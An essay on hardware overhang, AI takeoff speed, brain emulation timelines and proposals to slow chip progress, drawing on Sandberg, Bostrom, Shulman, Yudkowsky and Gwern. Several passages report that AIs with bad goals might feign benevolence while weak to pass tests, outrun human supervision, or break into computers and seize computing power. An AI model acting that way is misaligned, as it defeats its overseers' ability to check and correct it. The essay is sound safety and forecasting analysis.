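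The word "cheap" in the hardware argument causes another difficulty. Suppose it means $1,000, and the richest AI project can spend $1 billion. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the price of a human-level computer takes about forty years to fall from $1 billion to $1,000. If the price reaches $1,000 in 2040, the richest project could have bought one in 2000. An AI that arrived in 2040 would then be forty years late by Sandberg's standard, even though human-level hardware had only just become cheap, and the richest project could run a million copies. An early, gradual arrival would have had to come before the Munich talk. If human-level AI needs a thousand times more computing power than this example assumes, every date is twenty years later. Bostrom's upper and lower estimates for the brain differed by a factor of a thousand, so in 2010 nobody could tell whether the chance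 of an early arrival had already passed.

### Could AI arrive late but smoothly?

Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff, since people who expect AI to come late usually blame the software. This is a problem for sceptics who thought AI was at least a century away and also considered a sudden takeoff absurd. Holding both views requires a further assumption, such as that chips will stop improving soon or that the first AI will need far more computing power than estimates of the brain suggest.

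A less extreme possibility is that hardware and ideas can partly substitute for each other. Grace (2015), who worked at AI Impacts, described two extremes. In one, the brain uses simple ideas, and AI arrives as soon as somebody has a computer as powerful as the brain. In the other, the brain relies on important algorithms that nobody knows, and replacing them with brute force would take unimaginably large warehouses of computers. She thought most possibilities lay between these extremes. In those intermediate cases, even an AI that arrived late could use most of its developers' hardware.

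AI might also run into diminishing returns soon after it arrives. *Why AI may not foom* makes this argument with a toy model. Each possible improvement to an AI has a difficulty and a factor by which it raises performance, and the AI makes the most rewarding improvements first. The model groups the improvements into tiers that each double the software's quality. After completing a tier, the AI works twice as fast, so the doubling time stays constant only if the next tier is twice as difficult. If each tier is four times as difficult as the last, every doubling takes twice as long as the one before. After ten tiers, a doubling takes 1,024 times as long as the first, which cancels the advantage of a thousandfold hardware surplus. A late AI would then improve very quickly for a while and slow down later. This would limit how far the takeoff goes, but the thousand copies would still appear at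 once.

### Do copies help after the breakthrough?

Sandberg used serial bottlenecks to explain why AI would come late. The same bottlenecks would limit how much a thousand copies of that AI could speed up AI research.

Suppose a research programme would take one person a hundred years. A team could divide ninety years of the work, but the other ten consist of steps that must be done in order, including two years of waiting for experiments. A thousand copies of the researcher would finish the divisible work in about five weeks, then still need ten years for the rest. One mind thinking a thousand times as fast would do all its thinking in about five weeks and spend two years waiting for experiments. In this example, faster thinking helps much more than extra copies, though neither makes the programme close to a thousand times faster.

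Surplus hardware lets an AI program think faster only if the program can divide each thought among more processors. The brain does much of its work in parallel, which suggests that a program modelled on it could do this to some extent, but programs of other designs might not be able to.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to divide work as a separate resource. Research output is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the tools for splitting, coordinating and combining their work. In Epoch AI's example, engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive have to find, install and test possible improvements over several rounds. A good simulator would let them test many ideas at once, but without one, no number of engineers can remove the time that the rounds take. AI copies could work on building such tools, so the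 limit might loosen as the takeoff went on, but they would start with the tools that human researchers had left them.

Loosemore and Goertzel were more hopeful about experiments. Some experiments look unavoidably slow, such as those that require growing a silicon crystal before studying it, but a more intelligent experimenter might find a quicker test that answers the same question. Loosemore and Goertzel admitted that nobody can know in advance how often this would work.

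An overhang could still be dangerous even if bottlenecks slowed research. A thousand copies could write software, trade on markets or break into computers from the first day, and most of that work is easy to divide among them. The overhang determines how much AI labour appears at once, but how quickly AI then improves depends more on whether the copies can get past the research steps that must be done in sequence.

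### Would an early arrival be gradual?

Sandberg's early case leaves out the possibility that an AI learns to do more with the same machines. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that developers can put better AI software to use almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Shulman's 2008 equation had already described software improving on a fixed amount of hardware. A takeoff driven by software could therefore advance faster than Moore's law even without an overhang at the start.

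On the production-planning benchmark, faster processors alone would have doubled speed every eighteen months. Faster processors and better algorithms together doubled it about every seven months, with only human researchers doing the work. If the efficiency of a human-level AI rose at the same rate, one copy would become about 1,000 copies in six years, compared with twenty years under Moore's law at a doubling every two years.

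Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used a similar argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They noted that a large data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so AI could become much more efficient. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allowed a thousand faster and smarter AIs. They also noted that the hardware used to train an AI could run copies of it as soon as it was finished.

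Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also argues that, shortly after AI can do AI research without people, developers will be able to run enough copies to outnumber leading human researchers by orders of magnitude. If so, Sandberg's early case, in which the first AI uses almost all the available computing power, might never occur.

The more severe the serial bottlenecks, the later AI arrives and the more copies it starts with, but the more slowly each copy can improve the software. Forethought expresses this balance with a parameter *r*. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, and *r* falls when improvements get harder to find or researchers get in one another's way. Sandberg's reasons for expecting late software are also reasons to expect a low *r*. His conclusion that a late arrival would be sudden is therefore much better supported for the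 number of copies than for the speed of self-improvement.

Sandberg had no model for weighing the two effects. In a survey from the same year, he reported "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur" and thought this might be the most important and hardest problem to solve. Yudkowsky quotes the survey in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

### What happens if chips or software come sooner

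The table below applies the simple model to two worlds. In the software-limited world, a project can afford one human-level computer in 2020, but the program isn't ready until 2040. In the hardware-limited world, the program is ready in 2020, but no project can afford to run it until 2040. Computing power per dollar doubles every two years, so if chips arrive four years ahead of schedule, every budget buys four times as much computing power at any date.

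| Change | Software-limited world | Hardware-limited world |
|---|---|---|
| None | AI in 2040, about 1,000 copies | AI in 2040, one copy |
| Chips four years ahead | AI in 2040, about 4,000 copies: overhang grows | AI in 2036, one copy: no overhang |
| Software four years sooner | AI in 2036, about 250 copies: overhang shrinks | AI in 2040, one copy: no overhang |
| Both | AI in 2036, about 1,000 copies: overhang unchanged | AI in 2036, one copy: no overhang |

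In the hardware-limited world, faster chips do not make AI's arrival more gradual, because there is no hardware surplus to remove. If chip makers also permanently shortened the doubling time, the takeoff would be steeper, because it would follow the pace of hardware growth. Software research can still bring AI forward by making the program more efficient. A program that needs a quarter of the computing power can run in 2036, again with one copy.

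The table assumes that chips do not affect when the software is ready. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) describes several ways hardware and software are connected. Faster hardware lets the same algorithm perform better, and new software can make use of more processors in parallel. Hardware can also make an AI faster without making it more capable. Most importantly, cheaper experiments speed up the discovery of algorithms.

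This last connection could change the result for a software-limited world. With chips four years ahead, one human-level computer becomes affordable in 2016. If the extra experiments bring the program forward by two years, to 2038, the gap is 22 years and there is enough hardware for about 2,000 copies, fewer than 4,000 but more than the original 1,000. The faster chips shrink the overhang only if they bring the program forward by more than four years. If software always follows hardware after exactly twenty years, as a literal reading of the hardware argument suggests, faster chips bring AI forward and slower chips postpone it, without changing the overhang. Sandberg's serial bottlenecks imply that software responds much less to hardware, in which case slower chips would reduce the overhang.

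### Sandberg's policy ideas

Sandberg feared a late, sharp takeoff because the decisive insight might come after decades of disappointment, when most societies would be unprepared and there would be little time to make the AIs docile. Whoever moved first would gain a large advantage and be tempted to compromise on safety. But before proposing anything, he said the analysis needed further checking, and he expected a new Oxford programme on technological change to study how machine intelligence improves.

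Sandberg next suggested preparing institutions for a surprise. If AI made occasional significant advances but little overall progress, that would be a sign that software was the main limit. It might then be important to have researchers who recognised the risk, incentives against spreading the technology, limits on arms races, and perhaps even a deliberate slowing of Moore's law. Sandberg thought such institutions would be very hard to create, because almost by definition most groups would not expect a late breakthrough, and people have little incentive to maintain expensive protections against something that seems unlikely.

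Several writers wanted regulation to slow AI down so that developers had more time to make it safe. Others replied that competition between countries would defeat any such rules, citing failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In a paper on arms control, Shulman (2009) examined how controlling intelligent software would differ from controlling nuclear weapons. If the breakthrough came late, governments would also have to keep an agreement working through decades in which AI appeared to be stuck.

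Sandberg also considered removing the software limits early, so that AI would arrive before the hardware surplus grew. He called this "presumably very hard", since somebody would already have done it if it were easy. If serial bottlenecks are the problem, hiring more researchers would help only a little. Under the square-root rule from the earlier illustration, doubling the speed of AI research would take four times as many researchers.

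The remaining option was to bring about a different takeoff sooner, through brain emulation, despite the risk that slow progress in neuroscience would create a hardware overhang for emulation too. If work on emulation instead gave AI researchers the insights they lacked, Sandberg thought that would be relatively good, because it would lead to early, hardware-limited AI. This holds only if AI arrives while hardware is still scarce, because insights that came after twenty years of surplus hardware had built up would set off the sharp takeoff he wanted to avoid.

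### From a forecast to advice

The forecast that an early AI would be gentler does not by itself mean that people should try to make AI come early. The forecast compares worlds in which the software is easy to write with worlds in which it is hard, and speeding up research does not make the software easier to write. Faster research can reduce the hardware surplus only if AI is software-limited and the extra effort finds the missing programs sooner.

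Even then the gain may be small. Suppose a takeoff that starts with room for 1,000 copies would last three months. In Shulman's 2008 equation, halving the hardware doubles the length of the takeoff. Finishing the software two years sooner halves the surplus, so it adds three months to the takeoff but gives up 24 months of preparation. That trade is worthwhile only if a month during the takeoff is worth more than eight months beforehand. Finishing ten years sooner would reduce the surplus to 32 copies, and the takeoff would last nearly four years, even allowing for new hardware bought along the way. This is a better trade, because each added month of takeoff would give up fewer than three months of preparation. But few people could hope to bring AI forward by ten years, especially if serial bottlenecks were delaying it.

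Months during a takeoff could be especially valuable, because safety researchers would have real human-level AIs to study. But in *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that encountering ever smarter AIs as fast as possible is a good way to learn how to make them safe, since nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want.

The lost preparation time matters more if safety research also has serial bottlenecks. *A note about differential technological development* gives an invented example in which some parts of the safety work take 25 years however many people work on them. If AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Bringing AI forward by two years leaves the work a year short, even if the same effort also completes all the safety research that can be divided among people. Sandberg expected progress in AI to depend on a sequence of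 insights and experiments, and it would be odd to assume that progress in safety does not. His argument for expecting AI to arrive late is therefore also a reason not to hurry it.

A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* gave more weight to the transition itself, and considered a key quantity to be the time between people understanding roughly how to build general AI and the arrival of strong superintelligence. The commenter guessed that each doubling of this time might be worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. Keeping existing AI systems close to the best that current knowledge allows could lengthen it. This is probably the best case for basing advice on the 2010 forecast, though it depends on the commenter's guess and on how much people can lengthen the transition.

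*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats an overhang's effect on who can build AI as a separate reason to avoid one. In the worst case it describes, hardware becomes so cheap and powerful that anyone can create a superintelligent AI on a personal computer. Large, well-funded teams could reduce this risk by buying enough advanced hardware to build one first, but the paper concedes that their spending might speed up AI and leave less time to make it safe.

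*Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes three things people may want when they ask for a technology to come more slowly. They may want it to develop gradually, to arrive after certain other technologies, or to arrive further in the future, when more safety work is complete. Speeding up AI software to shrink an overhang makes development more gradual but brings AI sooner. Speeding up brain emulation could also cause it to arrive before AI, so its value depends partly on whether emulations would be safer than that AI.

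## Speeding brain emulation as a way round the overhang, 2008–2014

Sandberg had already studied what brain emulation would require when he suggested in 2010 that people might speed it up to prevent a late, sharp AI takeoff. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap after a workshop of neuroscientists, computing specialists and others in Oxford in May 2007. They divided the job into three parts: scanning a whole brain finely enough to resolve its synapses, using software to translate the scans into a model, and running the model at a useful speed. The translation requires knowing how each type of cell and synapse responds to signals.

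Sandberg and Bostrom thought a brain could be emulated without understanding how it produces intelligence. It would mostly be enough to have a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. An emulation project could therefore succeed without the rare insights that Sandberg thought were holding up AI. But it would need extra computing power, because a project that doesn't know which details matter has to simulate all of them.

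Computing power could therefore plausibly be the last of the three technologies to arrive. In that case, the makers of the first emulation would have little hardware to spare and might have to run it slowly. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, assumed that an emulation's cost is roughly proportional to its speed. If so, a project with enough memory but only a hundredth of the processing power needed for human speed could still run one emulation, which would take a hundred days to do one day's thinking.

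### How much computing an emulation needs

The computing power needed depends on how finely the model has to imitate the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum effects. In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that emulation would need a level between the fourth and sixth. Two participants were more optimistic, and two thought the first emulations might need elements of the eighth or ninth.

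The table gives the roadmap's estimates for emulating one human brain at normal speed. The earlier date in each range is based on the processing power a dollar buys growing tenfold every 3.7 years, as it had for supercomputers, and the later date on it growing tenfold every 6.4 years, as it had for ordinary computers.

| What the model simulates | Operations a second | Affordable for $1 million | Affordable for $1 billion |
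|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4: firing of neurons, state of synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 | 2008–2023 |
| Level 5: also currents and voltages inside each neuron | 10²² | 2033–2068 | 2022–2049 |
| Level 6: also concentrations of signalling and other chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 | 2033–2068 |
| Level 8: also proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052–2100 | 2041–2081 |

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is enough. A billion-dollar project would meet that date on either trend, but a million-dollar project would meet it only on the faster one.

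These are the dates when the computers become affordable. Emulation is hardware-limited only if the scanners and cell models are ready by then. If level 4 is enough and computing follows the faster trend, a billion-dollar project could already have bought the computers in 2008, when nobody could scan a human brain in the necessary detail. If emulation needs level 6 and computing follows the slower trend, even that project could not buy them until 2068, which leaves sixty years to finish the scanners and cell models. Emulation would therefore lead to a gradual takeoff mainly if brains turn out to be hard to simulate.

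A hardware surplus could also appear soon after the first emulation, even if computing power had been the last obstacle to building it. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that early emulations might need more detail than later ones, because researchers would not yet know what could be left out. If the first emulation worked at level 6 and researchers then found that level 4 was enough, the computing requirement would fall by a factor of ten million, and the machines that ran one emulation could run ten million. Hanson had predicted in 2008 that savings of several orders of magnitude would come easily.

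This kind of surplus comes from better software, not from hardware built up before emulation is ready, so finishing the scanning and neuroscience early would not prevent it, but experiments on small brains might. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted researchers to simulate the same system at several levels of detail and compare the results. Developers would then know which details were unnecessary before they emulated a human, and the first human emulation would already be efficient.

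### Which technology arrives last

The order in which the three technologies arrive also determines how much warning people get. Bostrom made this point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the book, discusses it. If computing power arrives last, researchers can emulate smaller brains before human ones. A mouse brain has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human brain, and by the roadmap's estimates its emulation becomes affordable 11 to 19 years earlier at the same level of detail. A macaque emulation would come three to five years before a human one. If cell models arrive last, even a mouse emulation won't work until researchers develop them, and by then the computers needed for a human emulation may already exist.

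Computers improve regardless of what emulation researchers do, because people buy them for other reasons. Scanning and cell modelling depend much more on research grants, so speeding up emulation would in practice mean funding those two. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that extra money could fairly easily expand scanning facilities but would do less for neuroscientific understanding. This is a problem for the proposal, because poor understanding of cells is the obstacle most likely to remain until hardware is plentiful.

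Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate when brain emulation might arrive by running a calculation 100,000 times with random inputs. Each run was a scenario with its own level of detail, usually near level 5, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a path for computing prices based on past data but eventually levelling off. Serious scanning research began at a random date within thirty years and typically took about a decade. Sandberg let the time needed for neuroscience vary much more, because he saw no good way to predict it. Emulation arrived once computing, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

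Emulation arrived before 2064 in half of the scenarios where it arrived at all, before 2053 in a quarter and before 2040 in only 2.4%. Hardware was the last of the three requirements to be ready in 56%, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all scenarios, computers never became good enough for emulation.

Sandberg measured the surplus by how many emulations $1 million could run when emulation first arrived, because he thought emulations would start to compete with human workers at about $1 million each. When hardware was the last requirement to be met, $1 million could run between a thousandth of an emulation and one. If the first emulation cost $1 billion, the price would take another 11 to 19 years to fall to $1 million at the roadmap's rates. Electricity might also limit the number of emulations, since in some scenarios a single one would use more power than the whole world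 was generating.

When scanning or neuroscience came last, the surplus could be enormous. The most densely clustered half of Sandberg's scenarios allowed fewer than a thousand emulations per million dollars, but a quarter allowed several billion and a tenth allowed 10¹⁶. The most extreme cases combined an unexpectedly simple brain with a very late breakthrough, and Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them. He also thought a breakthrough in neuroscience could take the public by surprise, like the late AI breakthrough he had feared in 2010. If scanning came last, a few brains might be templates for a very large number of emulations.

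Sandberg described his inputs as his own guesses, and the result that matters most for the overhang, whether hardware comes last, depends heavily on which data on computing he used. With data that the economist William Nordhaus had published in 2001, hardware came last in only 32% of the successful scenarios and neuroscience in 51%, so emulation usually arrived with a surplus of hardware. With the other data set, it usually arrived without one. Sandberg thought that other data did not change his conclusions drastically, which is fair for the median arrival date, since it moved only from 2064 to 2059, but not for the surplus.

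In the model, hardware-limited scenarios tended to come later than the others, partly because they include the brains that are hardest to simulate. Because this pattern compares brains of different difficulty, it is not an argument against speeding up the neuroscience. For any one brain, finishing the neuroscience sooner can only shrink the hardware surplus, just as finishing the software sooner does for AI.

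In a second 2014 paper, *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Sandberg and the computer scientist Peter Eckersley did advise on timing. They thought emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. This holds as long as scanning or neuroscience is what limits progress towards emulation. Once hardware is the limit, the only way to get emulation sooner is to make computers better or emulations more efficient.

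### Emulation before AI

Speeding up emulation might also make it arrive before AI. An online commenter reported that everyone at a workshop after one of the Singularity Summits, around 2010, wished that emulation would come first. The commenter had talked at length with some of the attendees, and had the impression that they feared a hard takeoff and weren't especially hopeful about emulation. Someone could share their wish and still doubt that funding emulation research would bring it about.

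Hanson thought emulation would arrive before other kinds of human-level AI even if nobody hurried it. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) starts from the premise that emulations will cause the next economic revolution on the scale of farming or industry, and he expected human-level AI by other methods to take centuries at past rates of progress. If he was right, the only overhang-related reason to hurry emulation is to have it before computers become too plentiful.

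In his 2012 talk, Hanson skipped the transition and described the world after it had settled down. Factories could then make workers as fast as they make machines, so the economy might double every month or even every week. Human wages would fall to the cost of running an emulation, and people would live on their investments. Hanson compared them to today's retirees, whom nobody kills for their property because that would threaten institutions everyone relies on.

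The comparison is only partly reassuring, because today's retirees share a society with workers who expect to retire themselves, while Hanson assumed a lightly regulated market in which emulations do nearly all the work. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) predicted that such a market would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group. A superorganism could save a copy of a worker at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short job and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might yield several times as much work from the same computers, enough to price more self-interested emulations out of the market.

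Competition would also push superorganisms to change their own minds in ways that raised output, even if the changes risked insanity or altered values. Shulman warned that the population might eventually care about nothing that people value. But the same readiness to accept deletion could make emulations trustworthy inspectors. Regularly restoring them from saved versions, as in Shulman's 2008 scenario, would keep them loyal and stop them from carrying secrets home. Rival states could therefore admit joint inspection teams and enforce a ban on dangerous technologies, and might eventually merge into a singleton.

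Shulman advised selecting and testing the first emulations carefully, so that whatever developed from them would have decent values. This takes time, and people would have more of it if the first emulations were expensive and few. If there were enough hardware to run a million copies on the first day, a developer would be under pressure to sell whichever emulation happened to work.

### Bostrom's objections

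Bostrom was more doubtful about promoting emulation than the people at the workshop. Grace summarised the relevant chapter of *Superintelligence* for the online reading group in *Superintelligence 27*. One of Bostrom's objections was that work on emulation may produce neuromorphic AI instead, which need not share any particular person's values. He thought this would probably be bad.

Differences in computing requirements make the objection stronger. A level 5 emulation needs 10²² operations a second, but Moravec thought an efficient program could match the brain with 10¹⁴. A computer just powerful enough to run one such emulation could run 100 million programs of the kind Moravec had in mind. A world with too little hardware for emulation may therefore have an enormous overhang for neuromorphic AI.

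In 2010 Sandberg was more hopeful about such a spillover, but his view depended on hardware still being scarce. The roadmap notes that the supercomputer Roadrunner reached 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in May 2008, fast enough to run 17 of Moravec's programs but about sixty times too slow to run one by Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain. Sandberg's hope is reasonable if the upper estimate is correct and the insights come soon, but Bostrom's fear is more reasonable if Moravec's figure is correct or the insights take decades.

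Bostrom also questioned whether emulations would lead to a slower takeoff. He thought they might if they were so inefficient that little surplus hardware existed, or if they were faster and more numerous than people but no smarter, but neither condition is certain. A slower takeoff would give people more chance to control events, but it would also make it more likely that several powers would share the outcome, which Bostrom considered bad. He had similar reservations about two other supposed advantages. People understand human minds better than artificial ones, but they don't know how a modified emulation would behave, and designers could deliberately make an AI easy to understand. An emulation might inherit human values, but one accurate enough to do a job might not be accurate enough to preserve them, and human values are not always admirable.

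Grace thought emulation might arrive more abruptly than AI. Technologies nearly always improve smoothly because people work out the design bit by bit, but emulation would copy a finished design from nature. A comment in the reading group's earlier discussion compares this to people trying to pick the lock on nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation keeps nearby. Better tools would give them none of it until the lock opened, and then they would get all of it at once.

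The comparison fits best if scanning or cell modelling is the last technology to become good enough for emulation. A nearly correct model of a human brain may be unable to do any useful work, so its economic value could jump from almost nothing to that of a skilled worker when researchers fix the last error. If computing comes last, researchers solve the design problem on mouse and monkey brains years before anyone can afford a human emulation, and the price then falls gradually. Grace's point makes a late breakthrough in neuroscience look more dangerous, but it doesn't refute Sandberg's case for hardware-limited emulation.

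Bostrom's remaining objection was that emulation would only postpone AI. People or emulations would probably build it later, so the world would go through two dangerous transitions. He expected the second to be less explosive than a direct transition to AI, because the emulations would already be numerous and fast. They would also have more time to think, since an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience a week in which the economy doubled as about nineteen years. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably makes the first transition less risky, but that its effect on the total risk from both is unclear.

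An example with invented numbers shows how the objections combine. Suppose a direct transition to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If emulation comes first, the transition to emulation carries a 5% risk and the later transition to AI a 10% risk, for a total of 14.5%. But the push for emulation may instead produce neuromorphic AI, which carries a 30% risk. The push is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting neuromorphic AI is below about 35%. If the later transition to AI carries a 16% risk instead of 10%, the push brings no benefit even if it never produces neuromorphic AI.

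Bostrom listed conditions under which promoting emulation looks better. The case is stronger if one is pessimistic about whether unaided humans can learn to control a superintelligence, since emulations might do better, or if one worries less than he did about neuromorphic AI, a second transition and a world of several powers. It is also stronger if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time. Extra funding is unnecessary if emulation is already fifty years ahead, and no realistic amount would let it overtake AI from fifty years behind.

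A funder who accepts these arguments still has to choose which part of emulation research to fund. Cell modelling is the part most likely to leave an overhang if it comes last, but also the part from which AI developers are most likely to learn how brains work. Scanning reveals less about how cells compute, at least directly, so it may be the safer investment for someone who fears neuromorphic AI. But according to Sandberg, if scans and fast computers are ready before the cell models, emulations could arrive suddenly and in very large numbers.

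## The case for slowing computing, 2008–2013

Supporters of emulation hoped to avoid a sudden takeoff by changing which technology arrived first. Several writers at or near the Singularity Institute considered slowing hardware progress instead. If cheap, idle computers make an AI that arrives late dangerous, the world might be safer if computers improved more slowly. Sandberg had mentioned slowing Moore's law in 2010 and doubted that anyone would want to. Between 2008 and 2013, other writers gave reasons to want it and asked whether it was possible, though few recommended it outright.

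### Computing power in place of understanding

One reason for slowing computing was the fear that researchers would build a powerful AI without understanding it, a concern unrelated to running many copies. Yudkowsky (2006) raised it in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a draft of a chapter that Oxford University Press published in 2008. Natural selection produced the human mind by keeping chance mutations that worked, and Yudkowsky thought researchers might similarly build an AI by accumulating algorithms that worked, then simply assume it would be friendly. Civil engineers avoid this problem because they only have to design one bridge that they know will carry 30-ton vehicles, without predicting whether an arbitrary structure would.

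More computing power lets people build AI with less understanding, because it makes trial and error cheaper. Suppose a developer could find a working design by testing a million candidates at $1,000 each, for a total of $1 billion. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same search would cost about $1 million twenty years later, and the developer would understand the result no better.

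Trial and error is much worse at finding a safe design, because a dangerous AI may pass the tests. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, an extended abstract from January 2011, Salamon and Bostrom pointed out that AIs with many different goals would pretend to be benevolent while they were weak. A developer who keeps whatever performs well would therefore keep some AIs with bad goals. Cheap computing presumably helps safety researchers too, since they can run more experiments. In 2013, Yudkowsky claimed only that unsafe AI probably benefits more from brute force than safe AI does.

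In another extended abstract from 2011, Shulman and Armstrong added that plentiful computing makes AI harder to supervise. Developers could use it to run AIs so fast, or in such great numbers, that people could no longer check in detail what the AIs were doing. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as its supervisor does almost three years of thinking in a day. To act without supervision, an AI would need very general ways of making decisions, which would make its behaviour harder to predict and constrain.

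The brute-force argument partly conflicts with the argument about idle hardware. An AI built by brute force would probably use most of the hardware its developers could afford, leaving little for running copies. If computing power can't replace insight, surplus hardware builds up, but cheap chips don't help careless developers much. Someone unsure whether computing power can replace insight still has a reason to prefer slower progress in chips, but should not give both dangers full weight.

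### Idle hardware and new factories

Salamon and Bostrom expected idle hardware. They cited Shulman and Sandberg's paper and reported that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck. They thought owners would keep adding copies of an AI until another copy earned less than its computation cost.

Salamon and Bostrom also wrote that the case for an intelligence explosion does not depend on whether Moore's law continues. Slower chips would mean fewer AIs at the start, but those AIs could still improve their own design. Salamon and Bostrom asked for research on safe designs and on ways to avoid an arms race, but they didn't advise anyone to slow chip development.

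Yudkowsky explained in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) why existing hardware matters more than new hardware once a takeoff begins. He returned to his example of the Chicago reactor. Its reaction took two minutes to double because it would have died out without the 0.6% of neutrons that appeared late, when fragments of the split atoms broke down. If the immediate neutrons alone had been enough to sustain the same rate of multiplication, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. In this analogy, an AI that has to wait for new chip factories is like the slow reaction, while one that can buy or steal far more computing power on existing servers, or rewrite its own software, is like the fast one.

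Yudkowsky thought that by the time such quick gains ran out, the AI might be able to invent much faster ways of making processors. So a limit on chip factories would have to begin years before the AI arrived, because a limit imposed during the takeoff would not remove machines already installed. Even an early limit would not stop the AI from rewriting its software.

According to the same paper, none of this would matter if each further gain in performance required exponentially more computing power. Millions of AIs would then achieve little more than a single AI. Chip makers would lose their reason to build new factories, because faster chips would hardly be more useful than old ones, and Moore's law would end without anyone trying to slow it.

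### Safety ahead of capability

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, and Salamon discussed these themes at greater length in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They called the hardware surplus a "computing overhang" and thought it might let copies of the AI quickly outnumber people. They mainly recommended "differential intellectual progress", which means advancing AI safety faster than AI capability, so that the first AI beyond human level is safe.

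Shifting effort from capability research to safety research is different from slowing all research. Suppose powerful AI is 15 years away and the safety work needs 20. If all research slows to half speed, AI arrives after 30 years and the safety work is finished after 40, which is still too late. If people instead move enough effort from capability to safety, the safety work might take 14 years and AI 16, so the safety work would be finished first even though the total amount of research may not change.

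Muehlhauser and Salamon applied Bostrom's idea of differential technological development to knowledge about a single technology. Slowing chip progress serves their aim only if capability research depends on cheap computing more than safety research does. The brute-force argument is a reason to think so, but the comparison is a judgement about two kinds of research, and safety research had barely begun in 2012.

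### Gwern on chip factories

*Slowing Moore's Law*, a 2012 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, examines whether anyone could slow computing and how. Gwern discussed slower chips as a way to delay brain emulation, not to shrink an overhang. Published estimates of the computing power needed for emulation ranged from 10¹⁸ operations a second, which supercomputers were expected to reach in 2019, to 10⁴³, which they were expected to reach in 2111. AI written from scratch might need far less. Slower chips would therefore make emulation less likely to arrive before such AI, and slower software research would make it more likely to, but slowing both might only delay both technologies.

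Gwern devoted very little of the essay to why emulation should be delayed. He wrote that people frequently regard emulations as untrustworthy and dangerous. A Hacker News reader complained that about 8,000 words depended on this one sentence, with no real rationale. Gwern called the desirability of emulation contentious and said he could not make the "very solid case" that interfering with chips would require. He assumed such a case for the sake of argument and went on to discuss feasibility.

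Slower chips would reduce the overhang by leaving less surplus hardware for AI written from scratch, but they would also hold back brain emulation, which participants in the Singularity Summit workshop had wanted to come first.

Gwern thought chip factories were the place to intervene because there were so few. Fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips. About 20 could still manufacture at the old scale of 130 nanometres, but only five could do so at 22 or 20. The rising cost of factories explains much of this drop. A new factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was spending more than $9.3 billion on one in 2012. On these figures, the cost doubled roughly every five years. TSMC planned to spend at least $26 billion on its next factory, about as much as the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars.

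Restrictions on large factories were meant to make chips cost more and improve more slowly. Gwern argued that they would do this even if they encouraged people to build small factories, because chips are cheap only when factories make them in enormous numbers, and small factories would be less efficient. Secret production would also be difficult. An advanced chip factory needs vast clean rooms, tens of megawatts of electricity and a great deal of very pure water, whereas people can make illegal drugs in small, simple laboratories.

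### What two accidents showed

No one had tried to slow Moore's law, so Gwern looked at accidents. In December 2010 the voltage at a Toshiba memory-chip factory dropped for about 0.07 seconds. The factory needed two days to return to full production, and world output of that type of memory fell by about 7.5% for the quarter. This shows that chip supply is fragile, but a drop in one quarter's output isn't the same as slower technical progress.

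The October 2011 floods in Thailand are closer to the example Gwern needed. They struck a region with about a quarter of the world's capacity for making hard drives. Until then, the price of hard drive storage had been halving every year. In March 2011 Gwern had paid $51 for a 1.5-terabyte drive, or $34 a terabyte. If the trend had continued, a terabyte would have cost $17 a year later, but the cheapest drive he could find cost $60 a terabyte. Prices were almost two years behind the trend.

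Gwern predicted that once the factories reopened, prices would return to their old rate of improvement but would not catch up, even though research had continued in the meantime. Even that was too optimistic. He forecast that a dollar would buy 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought only 33. The storage company Backblaze, whose figures he quotes, saw its cost per gigabyte fall by 45% in the two years to January 2011 but by only 26% in the two years to January 2017.

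This suggests that a disruption can do lasting damage to a trend. But the hard-drive industry was also shrinking to three manufacturers at the time, and customers were moving from desktop computers to tablets, so progress might have slowed even without the floods. The chip trend might also end on its own. Gwern cited economic models in which the rising cost of factories began to slow it between 2015 and 2025.

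### Could a slowdown hold?

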